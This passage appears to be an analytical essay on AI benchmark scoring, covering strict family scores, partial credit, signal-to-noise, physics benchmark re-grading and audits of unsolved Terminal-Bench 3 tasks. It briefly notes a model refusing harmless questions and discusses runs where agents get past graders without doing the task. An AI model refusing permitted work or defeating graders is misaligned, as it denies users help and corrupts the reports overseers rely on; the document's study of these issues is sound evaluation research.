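where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This fraction is the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six are all correct. It is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. A single mistake in 24 attempts therefore cuts the score for that family from 100% to 33%.

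The five best models had pass@1 scores of 96% to 98%, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest at 92.4%.

### Why the family scores are not lower

If errors were independent, a model that was right 96% of the time would have a 52% chance (0.96¹⁶) of getting 16 correct answers in a row. At 98%, the chance would be 72%. The real average of 85.8% is much higher because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly.

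If a model always fails the same 4% of the questions (about 22) and always answers the rest correctly, its family score is 84% even if each failed question belongs to a different one of the 136 families. If it always fails 2% of the questions, its family score is 92%. The real average lies between these two figures.

Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass@1 of 95.6%, which would give a family score of 49% if all 16 attempts were independent. Its actual family score was 80.5%. Most of the difference comes from repeated failures on the same question. The model's chance of answering one question correctly four times in a row was 93.8%, compared with 84% for independent attempts. Raising 93.8% to the fourth power, for the four questions in a family, gives 77%. The remaining 3 points or so come from failures on different questions in the same family.

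Kelly and colleagues present the family score as a measure of *reliability*, meaning how consistently a model succeeds, not how stable a benchmark score is. But a model that always solves three questions in a family and never solves the fourth scores zero for that family, even though its results are the same on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to this pattern. It had a 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row, barely below its pass@1 of 97.8%, so most of the drop to its family score of 92.4% comes from grouping the questions in fours. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost family score to questions a model never answered correctly, and half to answers that varied between attempts.

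The strict rule also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on the family score. The gap more than quadrupled, but the margins of error almost tripled, so the evidence for a difference grew much less than the gap did. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking, and the differences within both pairs were well inside the margins of error.

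Rare events also matter more under the strict rule. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. That is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to show how well a model serves its users, but refusals don't show whether the model can count mugs.

### Are the questions really easy?

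Four people attempted each of the original questions, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the 315 candidate questions, 80.3% of their answers were correct. The makers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. On the 136 originals that remained, 90.8% of the answers were correct. Part of that rise comes from removing the questions people failed.

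On a single attempt, the best models therefore did better than these people. There is no human family score to compare with 85.8%, because none of the people attempted the variants or repeated a question. Of the 136 originals, 86 (63%) were answered correctly by all four people, so people make slips on easy questions too. The family score shows how often models fall short of a perfect score, but not whether they are less consistent than people.

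The quality check removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human test, for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers and variants that changed the task. A strict benchmark needs careful checking when even questions this simple have so many faults. Kelly and colleagues later had Claude Fable 5.2 examine answers that their grader, another AI model, had marked wrong. It judged only 3% of them to be possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all attempts. The figure is approximate because Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models under test and examined only one failed answer for each model and question, but grading errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

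In a family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. The variant had passed a manual check, so it may just be harder for models. But a faulty question could produce the same pattern, and any model that failed it would lose credit for the whole family.

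### Partial credit in a school exam

Benchmark makers can also choose a rule between all-or-nothing scoring and equal credit for every check. Vietnam's national school-leaving exam does this for questions that ask pupils to judge four statements as true or false:

| Correct statements | Exam mark | Equal credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
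| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This scale is *convex*, meaning that each further correct statement adds at least as much as the one before. One advantage is that guessing earns less than it would with equal credit for each statement. A pupil who tosses a coin for each statement averages 0.50 points per question with equal credit, 0.31 on the exam's scale and 0.06 under all-or-nothing scoring.

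*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the official rules to eight models. Each model averaged between 0.020 and 0.159 points less per question than it would have earned with equal credit. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly but earned only 0.884 points per question. On the 2025 history exam, that small loss lowered it from the 90th to the 77th percentile among 481,293 candidates.

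The scale can also rank models differently than the share of correct statements does. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 93.5% of the statements correctly, slightly more than Qwen3.5-27B, but scored slightly lower, at 0.881 points per question. The difference is too small to show that either model is better.

The 2026 biology exam is a clearer example. Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of 16 statements correctly, with 3, 2, 3 and 3 correct on the four questions, and earned 1.75 points. Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving the same four answers to every question without reading any of them. This blind strategy also got 11 statements right, with 2, 4, 1 and 4 correct on the four questions, but earned 2.35 points. It scored higher because it happened to get all four statements right on two of the questions.

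If every correct statement earned equal credit, two models with the same number correct would get the same mark, but that is hardly a better measure of biology. Sixteen statements are too few to tell knowledge from luck, and a scale that gives extra credit for complete questions rewards lucky guesses more when they happen to complete a question. Nguyen and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy overstates the competence the exam would certify. They are right if the aim is to predict an exam mark, because the ministry's scale determines the mark. But that doesn't show that the scale measures knowledge of history or biology better than equal credit does.

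### When strictness is justified

All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when the intended use requires complete success. Few people would trust a compression program with their only copy of a file if it destroyed one file in a thousand. A model that reads thousands of meter photographs overnight, with nobody checking the results, also needs to succeed repeatedly. The number of repetitions in the test should reflect the use, because benchmark makers can push a consistency score as low as they like by requiring more of them. If a person or a program can catch a wrong answer and let the model try again, the chance of at least one success in several attempts is more informative.

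Many users do not need every feature of a program. Someone replacing a text-processing tool, for example, may use only a few of its options. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving important tests up to 100 times the weight of tests for obscure features, or checking whether other software that depends on the program still works with the new version. Under either rule, a serious failure would still count heavily, but one unfair test of an obscure feature would no longer decide the result.

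A strict rule also requires fairer checks than a lenient one. If one in every thousand tests is impossible to pass, a score based on the share of tests passed barely changes. But if each task has 770 tests and the faults are spread at random, about 54% of tasks will contain at least one, so no model can score above about 46% under a rule that requires passing every test. In Humanity's First Exam, one question with a wrong answer key lowers the highest possible pass@1 by 0.2 points and the highest possible family score by 0.7.

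Makers who use a strict rule should therefore publish the partial scores too, as the makers of both benchmarks did. In the ProgramBench launch results, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52% of the tests on average, but its main score was the same as a dummy program that passed none would get.

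## What the spread between models' scores shows

Humanity's First Exam showed that a stricter scoring rule can more than quadruple the gap between two models' scores while adding much less to the evidence that one model is better. A wide gap may mean that a benchmark separates models well, as makers of new benchmarks like to claim, but luck and defective tasks can also create a gap between equally good models, and defective tasks can shrink a real one.

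### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose ten models are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of passing any task. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, their highest and lowest scores will be about 22 points apart on average. On 500 tasks, the gap will be about 7 points. Smaller benchmarks therefore tend to produce wider spreads. Testing more models also tends to widen the spread. With only three of these models, the average gap on 50 tasks would be about 12 points.

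An evaluator can judge a gap between two models by comparing it with its standard error. If the models pass shares p₁ and p₂ of n tasks, and their results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n).

If two models pass 80% and 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.7 points, so the 10-point gap is 3.7 standard errors. Two equally good models would score that far apart less than once in 4,000 comparisons.

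### What defective tasks do to a gap

Now suppose a share d of the tasks is defective. A model passes a share q of the sound tasks and a share f of the defective ones. The sound tasks contribute (1 − d)q to its score and the defective ones contribute df, so

observed score = (1 − d)q + df.

Take the same two models, which pass 80% and 70% of sound tasks, and let 150 of the 500 tasks be defective, so that d is 0.3. The scores depend on how the models do on those 150 tasks:

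| Results on the defective tasks | Better model | Weaker model | Better model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No defective tasks) | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Both fail all of them | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| Both pass all of them | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
| Weaker model passes half, better model none | 56% | 64% | −8 points |

If both models fail every defective task, the gap shrinks to 7 points. Its standard error grows to 3.2 points because scores near 50% vary the most. The gap therefore falls from 3.7 to 2.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 40 comparisons. An evaluator can recover some of the lost evidence by comparing the models task by task. Tasks that both models fail then have no effect, and the gap is about 3.1 standard errors, the same as if the benchmark contained only the 350 sound tasks.

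In the last row, the weaker model leads by 8 points. This is about 2.6 standard errors, so a reader who saw only the scores would think the result was clear. More tasks of the same kind would make it look more certain.

Defects that affect all models equally therefore hide differences, while defects that affect them unequally can invent differences. For models A and B, the observed gap is

(1 − d)(q_A − q_B) + d(f_A − f_B).

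If A is better on the sound tasks, B can overtake it only by leading on the defective tasks by more than (1 − d)/d times A's real lead. This table shows how large B's lead on the defective tasks would have to be:

| Share of defective tasks | A really leads by 2 points | A really leads by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 points | impossible |
| 15% | 11 points | 57 points |
| 30% | 5 points | 23 points |

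A benchmark with a few faults can therefore still separate models that differ a lot. It is much less trustworthy for measuring the small differences between leading models, which are the ones companies advertise.

Models differ in how they handle defective tasks. One may have memorised the original solution, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done when it solved 31 almost impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Another may name functions or write formulas the way the task's author does. A tight memory limit can also lower one model's score far more than another's.

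### The ratio of signal to noise

Companies that train language models need to know which score gaps to trust, because they base expensive decisions on them. To choose between two collections of training text, they often train a small model on each, compare the two models on a benchmark, and then train a large model on the collection whose model scored higher. This works only if the benchmark would rank large models trained on the same collections in the same order.

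Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI investigated which benchmarks do. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define three quantities:

- *Signal* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the group's mean score.
- *Noise* is how much one model's score varies near the end of its training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training goes on. The last few are almost equally good, so differences between their scores are mostly random. Noise is the standard deviation of those scores divided by their mean.
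- The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the first divided by the second.

Suppose a group of models scores from 30% to 50% on one benchmark, and the scores of a typical model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points. On another benchmark, the same models score from 60% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the checkpoints' mean is close to the group's, the ratios are about 10 and 20. The second benchmark is therefore twice as good at telling the models apart, even though its spread is half as large.

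The researchers used models trained on 25 different collections of text, in seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For every pair of collections, they checked whether the small models' scores put the two in the same order as the largest models' scores. The share of pairs in the same order is the benchmark's *decision accuracy*, which would be about 50% if the small models' scores gave no information about the largest models' order.

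The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy, which accounts for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy. A wide spread between models' scores therefore didn't show whether their ranking would hold at a larger scale unless the evaluator also knew how noisy the scores were.

One of the benchmarks, Minerva MATH, was too hard for the small models, which almost never produce the exact answer to its problems. With exact answers as the measure, the ratio was 1.9 and the small models' scores put 51% of pairs in the right order, about what chance would give. Heineman and colleagues then used the same problems but measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the correct answer, which gave models credit for getting closer. This made the benchmark far more informative, raising the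 ratio to 88.6 and the decision accuracy to 90%.

The ratio is an imperfect guide even to this narrow question. SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, had a ratio of 23.8 among models with 1 billion parameters, but smaller models' scores put only 59.7% of the pairs in the right order. The study also covers only noise from training, and its test of rankings stops at 1 billion parameters, far below the size of today's leading models. Outsiders can rarely repeat the calculation for commercial models because their developers do not publish checkpoints.

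### Why a high ratio does not establish validity

Decision accuracy measures how well small models' rankings on a benchmark predict large models' rankings on the same benchmark. It can be high even if the benchmark doesn't measure what it is meant to. For example, if a mathematics exam is printed in tiny type, and both small and large models score higher when they read tiny type better, the exam can have high decision accuracy even if its scores don't reflect mathematical ability.

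The ratio also does not reveal tasks that every model fails. Adding 150 impossible tasks to 350 sound ones multiplies every score by 0.7. Signal and noise are both divided by a mean score, which falls by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same even though 30% of the tasks are now impossible.

Defects that affect models unequally are worse, because they can raise the signal-to-noise ratio. If one model has memorised the solutions to half of the defective tasks, it will pass those tasks at every checkpoint, so its advantage adds to the signal but adds hardly any noise.

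Heineman and colleagues found weak evidence that a low ratio can point to faulty questions. An earlier audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, had found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors. Ten of those were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios, where chance alone would put about seven. Still, scores on the 16 subjects with the highest ratios predicted the order of the larger models better than scores on the whole test did, by 2.6 percentage points.

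### Physicists re-grade six benchmarks

If defects that affect all models equally hide gaps between their scores, and defects that affect models unequally create false gaps, then correcting a benchmark should widen some gaps and close others. Both happened in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a large audit led by physicists at Yale University. The audit set out to explain why AI models had low scores on physics benchmarks when physicists who used them in their work found them very capable.

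The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 questions from six physics benchmarks, using only questions with definite answers and no images. UGPhysics (undergraduate problems), PHYBench (problems up to Physics Olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) draw on existing exercises. Experts wrote the questions in HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (the theory of solids and liquids) and CritPt (research-level physics).

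Reviewers then attributed each failure to the benchmark if the question or the official answer was faulty, to the grader if it had rejected a correct answer, and to the model only if neither applied.

| Benchmark | Cases | Faulty question or answer | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
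| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | 308 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

One of PHYBench's problems shows how a grader can reject a correct answer. Three identical balls lie on a smooth surface, touching each other, with a rope tied around them. A fourth ball of the same kind rests on top and pushes them apart. The task is to find the tension in the rope if each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the official answer was (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

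P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = (√6/18)P,

so the two are equal. But PHYBench's grader measures how many edits would turn one expression into the other, and it gave the answer zero points out of 100.

The faults in the questions were sometimes just as clear. One PRISM-Physics question offered three choices for the time an electron took to reach a detector, but gave neither a distance nor a speed. An HLE-Physics question asked for a ratio of two quantities that can never be negative, but its official answer was −√2. The reviewer traced this to an error in the last step, which should have given 2 − √2.

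A CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use for the particles' spins. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

Reviewers removed the faulty questions from four of the benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired 48 and removed three. Ansari and colleagues then graded all six with an AI judge that can recognise equivalent formulas. In this table, each score is the average over four attempts, except that the original CritPt scores are averages over five:

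| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 | 20.0 → 2.6 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 | 5.5 → 9.8 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 | 8.3 → 4.3 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 | 6.3 → 13.8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 10.5 → 9.2 |
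| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 | 14.6 → 32.9 |

Every score rose, but the range between the three models grew on three benchmarks and shrank on the other three.

### Why some gaps closed and others widened

After the correction, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last place to first on PHYBench. It had originally scored 20 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of about three standard errors and enough to convince most readers that Gemini was better at physics. The corrected scores were 0.3 points apart. The original gap probably reflected how each model writes formulas, because the grader gave higher scores to answers that looked like the official ones. The new order means little, since differences of 2 or 3 points on 87 questions are well within the sampling error.

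On HLE-Physics, the range widened instead, from 6.3 points to 13.8, and the formula explains most of the increase. The reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions, or 43%. If all three models had failed all of those questions, removing them would have widened the range to 6.3/0.57, or 11.0 points.

The other 2.8 points may come from how Ansari and colleagues chose which questions to audit. On four of the benchmarks, reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in an earlier run. They could therefore remove a faulty question that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, but not one that it had passed and the other models had failed.

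The scores on HLE-Physics are consistent with such an advantage. GPT-5.6-Sol passed the equivalent of 96 questions before the correction and 91 after it. Fable 5 dropped from 95 to 88, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 83 to 75. Each rival lost about three more passes from the removals than GPT-5.6-Sol did. On 116 questions, three passes equal nearly 3 points, which is also GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5. Random variation between runs could also produce a difference of that size.

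The wider range on CritPt is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The original scores came from Artificial Analysis, which tested all 70 challenges. The official solutions are not public, so the Yale reviewers wrote their own, but they covered only 56 challenges because they lacked experts. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone repaired the questions.

The choice of challenges cannot explain that result. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges is about 23 passes. Even if all 23 had been among the 56, the score would have been only 40%. At least 42 points must therefore come from the grading, the solutions or the test conditions. In the new evaluation, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 could use tools, for example to run code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro could not. This difference may have widened the range by adding to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33-point deficit.

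### How far to trust the re-grading

The table of causes attributes only 19 of 308 cases to the models, but the remaining 94% can't be taken as the share of all physics questions that are faulty. On four benchmarks, the reviewers examined 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and none of the 252 it had passed. Faulty questions are more common among those a strong model fails, so they also build up in a benchmark whose makers select questions that way. Yeadon and colleagues, who did not select questions by failure, found that 16 of 99 HLE physics questions had wrong official answers. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of 202, but they also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions.

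Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed about the cause of failure in 56 of them (29%), which a third reviewer then settled. In 34 of the 56, they disagreed over whether the question or the grader was faulty, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, one reviewer did. Even if all 22 had been decided against the model, it would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases (14%), so the main finding would still hold.

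The use of AI in the review is a more serious concern. The reviewers of the failed questions saw a preliminary review that an AI model had written, and the experts who wrote solutions for CritPt could use AI tools, though they had to verify the results themselves. Only one expert handled each CritPt challenge. If some of them relied on a model's reasoning, the new answers would agree with models too often. A separate correction by Anthropic gives some reassurance, although the company was testing its own model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and the model then scored 88.4%.

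Ansari and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are close to saturated. The scores support this for the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises, where every corrected score is above 84%, but for CritPt they support it only among the strongest models. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, scored 28% on the corrected version of CritPt, so that benchmark can still separate weaker models from stronger ones.

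The remaining failures also show more about the models than the original failures did. On one HLE question, GPT-5.6-Sol found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but the model added their reciprocals instead. On another, about an exploding projectile, it used a rule about the fragments' centre of mass that applies only if they all land at the same time.

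### When rankings survive errors

On four of the six physics benchmarks, the correction left the order of the three models unchanged, although scores rose by as much as 82 points. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, considers this stability the main reason benchmarks have been useful. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another even when the scores do not. So a benchmark with many errors could still show which model is better.

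The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs in much the same way as the originals. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their order hardly changed. In one version of the new test, none of the original test's top 13 models moved by more than one place.

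Hardt's group went further with ImageNot, a dataset they made as different from ImageNet as they could. They chose web pictures by the surrounding text, without human checking. The Max Planck Institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when they trained the well-known ImageNet models from scratch on this noisy data, the models ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet.

There is also a mathematical argument. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, consider questions with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam. A wrong answer key on such a question fails every model that is right and passes every model that is wrong. If a share a of the keys is correct, and the errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes, the expected gap between two models is

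(2a − 1) × the true gap.

With 70% of the answer keys correct, a 10-point lead shrinks to 4 points. But the lead stays positive as long as more than half of the keys are correct, so a large enough test will still show which model is better.

Dorner and Hardt conclude that, on a fixed budget, labeling more questions once each is better for ranking models than labeling fewer questions several times, even though the answer key is less accurate. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, and the benchmark's makers can pay for 1,500 answers. They could label 500 questions three times and take the majority answer, which would be right 89.6% of the time, or they could label 1,500 questions once. If two models answer 80% and 70% of the questions correctly and err independently, the expected gap between their scores is 2.9 standard errors under the first plan and 3.8 under the second.

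This advice does not transfer easily to hard benchmarks. It depends on new questions taking almost no work to produce, but a question for Humanity's Last Exam or a task for ProgramBench takes a good deal. The advice also applies only to ranking models, and Dorner and Hardt make an exception for anyone who needs to know how accurate a model is.

The proof assumes that the keys are at least as accurate on questions that only the better model gets right as on those that only the weaker model gets right. This can fail if the weaker model was trained on part of the test, including its wrong keys, because it then earns points for repeating them. The last row of the first table shows the same problem in another form.

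ImageNet shows how close a benchmark can come to that situation without harm. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that 6% of its test labels were wrong. The paper's project page, *Label Errors*, reports that removing the wrong labels did not change the ranking of 34 models. On the mislabelled photographs alone, however, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The stronger models had probably learned the labellers' typical mistakes from the training data. At an error rate of 6%, a model that was 1 point ahead on the correctly labelled photographs would lose its overall lead only if it were about 16 points behind on the mislabelled ones. At 30%, a little over 2 points would be enough.

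A high error rate does not always change a ranking. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the final figure was 42%, and that the corrected version raised every model's score but left the rankings mostly unchanged. The errors must have affected the models about equally. The repairs in HLE-Verified also left the order of seven models unchanged, apart from one tie.

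PHYBench is the counterexample, because its defects were mostly in the grader, which favoured one way of writing formulas over another. A wrong answer key usually fails every model that answers correctly, but a grader that rejects certain formats, or a test that requires a certain function name, gives models different scores depending on how they usually format answers or name functions.

Unequal preparation can distort rankings even when every task is sound. The image models in the ImageNet studies all learned from the same training set, but language models learn from whatever their developers collect, and some have been trained on much more material resembling a given test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) notes that benchmarks for similar skills often rank the same language models differently. Hardt compares ranking unequally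 prepared models to choosing between a better student who has not prepared and a worse one who has. The paper proposes training every model on the same practice material for a test before giving it that test, but evaluators often don't have permission to train commercial models.

Combining many tests into one ranking adds another weakness. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses on a third, and no other models are ranked. A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two weaker models are added. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tests but between B and A on the third, so A drops to fourth there. A's average place becomes 2.0 and B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models has changed the order of the leaders on popular benchmarks in this way.

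Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, accepts that rankings can stay correct even when a benchmark is quite flawed, but insists that this has to be shown for each benchmark. In *Compass and certificate*, he distinguishes two uses of a score. A developer who wants to know whether a change improved a model can use the score as a compass, which only has to point in the right direction. A regulator or customer deciding whether a model is good enough needs the score itself to be accurate. Even the direction can be wrong, though. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article about Koyejo's own search for flawed questions, stresses that such questions can make weaker models look better than stronger ones.

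When both models from the start of this section failed all the defective tasks, their scores of 56% and 49% ranked them correctly, so a developer choosing between them would have picked the better one. But a company that needed a model able to do at least three-quarters of such work would have rejected both, although the better one could do 80% of it.

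## Finding out why no model passes a task

Every model may fail a task because the task is too hard, because the container crashes before the model can start, or because the grader requires a file name that nobody could guess. Running more attempts does not show which cause is responsible. If 33 independent attempts all fail, the true pass rate is probably below 9%, but any of these problems could make it that low. Even so, makers of hard benchmarks often present a task that every model fails as work that AI cannot yet do.

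### What control runs prove

Benchmark makers learn more from control runs. Three kinds are common:

| Control run | Correct result | What the wrong result means | What the correct result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | The solution, the grader or the environment is broken | Whether the grader accepts other good solutions |
| Empty answer | Fail | The grader rewards doing nothing | Whether it accepts other invalid work |
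| Attempt to pass without doing the task | Fail | The grader accepts invalid work | Whether a cleverer attempt would get through |

For an unsolved task, the reference solution matters most, because if it passes, the grader accepts at least one solution. The grader may still reject other good solutions, as happened with the pylint task.

A single run of the reference solution can also miss an unreliable grader. If the grader wrongly rejects correct work one time in five, the run has an 80% chance of passing, and makers would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. Such a grader can't explain a long series of failures, though, since correct work would still usually pass.

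In the third control, the evaluator tells a model to pass the task by any means, then checks whether it did the work. If the model fails, this shows only that this particular model didn't find a way to fool the grader.

The empty answer exposed a serious fault in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Some of the simulated customers make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks, the grader compares the database before and after the conversation, and the agent passes if nothing has changed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that never does anything passes all of them. They make up 6% of the retail part of the benchmark and 38% of the airline part. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline part, less than it would have scored by doing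 nothing.

The impossible requests are reasonable tasks, because a customer service agent has to know when to refuse. But the grader cannot distinguish a refusal from silence. The grader could also require the agent to tell the customer that the change is impossible. If that is impractical, the makers should at least publish the empty agent's score, since 35% is a poor result when doing nothing scores 38%.

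The empty answer is less informative about a task that no model passes, because it will usually fail too. If it passes, the models are probably doing something they shouldn't do.

### The unsolved tasks in Terminal-Bench 3

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to sort unsolved tasks by cause. It uses the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, which covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. Of those runs, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by AI agents and the rest were controls: 4,668 attempts to get past the grader, 1,605 runs of reference solutions and 1,309 empty answers.

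On 125 tasks, no ordinary attempt passed. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues checked these tasks for possible causes in a fixed order and gave each task the first label that applied:

| Order | Finding | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| 2 | Infrastructure caused at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure failure | 8 |
| 3 | Strong evidence shows that a run got past the grader | Passable only by defeating the grader | 4 |
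| 4 | The reference solution passed every recorded run | Credible unsolved task | 78 |
| 5 | None of these | Uncertain | 21 |

Iron-codex and pipeline-tied-weights both have a pass rate of 0%, but only the iron-codex result is evidence of what the agents could not do. Agents attempted iron-codex 33 times. The reference solution passes, infrastructure was not the main cause of failure, and half of the failed attempts produced more than 275,000 tokens (short pieces of text), so the agents had plenty of opportunity to work on the problem. On pipeline-tied-weights, infrastructure failures ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done any substantial work.

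The 78 credible tasks are 12% of the 639, whereas before the audit a reader might have concluded that 20% were beyond the agents. The rest of that 20% is 47 tasks, but 21 of them only lack evidence and may not be faulty. The archive apparently held no usable run of the reference solutions for those 21, because it recorded no successes and a recorded failure would have put the task in the first group. One new run of each reference solution would settle part of the uncertainty.

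The evidence for the 78 is also uneven. Only 25 have two or more recorded runs of the reference solution, and the other 53 depend on a single run.

More seriously, the checks do not detect unstated requirements. In SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found 15 tasks that no system solved until engineers repaired the instructions. The tests and reference solutions stayed the same, so the original tasks would have looked like credible unsolved tasks under the Terminal-Bench 3 rules, provided their environments worked. 78 is therefore better read as an upper estimate. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues call the 78 tasks "candidates" and do not claim that they are inherently hard.

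Some of the labels also rest on judgements by AI models. In a check of 53 disputed runs, a panel of AI judges was unanimous on 48, but its majority agreed with a person's label on only 41. Changing the cut-off for infrastructure failures mattered less, moving one to three tasks. One of the auditors, Bercovich, is also a reviewer of the benchmark, which gave the auditors access to the records. They still reported problems with more than a third of the unsolved tasks.

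### Rejected tasks can look hard too

The same archive includes 555 submissions that never entered the benchmark. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues compared the reasons for rejection with how often agents had passed the tasks:

| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| Grader too closely fitted to one solution, or task too hard | 0.10 |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 0.17 |
| Broken or unpredictable | 0.18 |
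| Grader accepts invalid work | 0.41 |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 0.45 |
| Not difficult enough | 0.64 |

Pass rates help identify tasks that are too easy, but a low pass rate doesn't distinguish sound, difficult tasks from ambiguous or broken ones. Agents had attempted 349 of the tasks that reviewers rejected, and about 42% of these had a pass rate of 0.2 or less. A filter that accepted every task in that range would have let in nearly 150 rejected tasks.

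An AI model read each discussion once and could assign only one reason per task. The first row also combines a fault with real difficulty. The exact averages are less reliable than the general finding that defective tasks often have low pass rates.

For tasks that agents sometimes pass, the auditors also measured the fewest tokens used in any successful attempt. The median was 24,829 for rarely passed tasks and 12,388 for easier ones. Part of that gap arises because easier tasks have more successes, and the lowest of ten token counts will usually be smaller than the lowest of two. The measure can't be used for unsolved tasks.

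### Adding a fact and running the task again

If a reviewer suspects that the instruction omits something essential, the makers can add the missing information and have the models try again. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose a series of such tests, with hints that reveal more each time, but have not run them.

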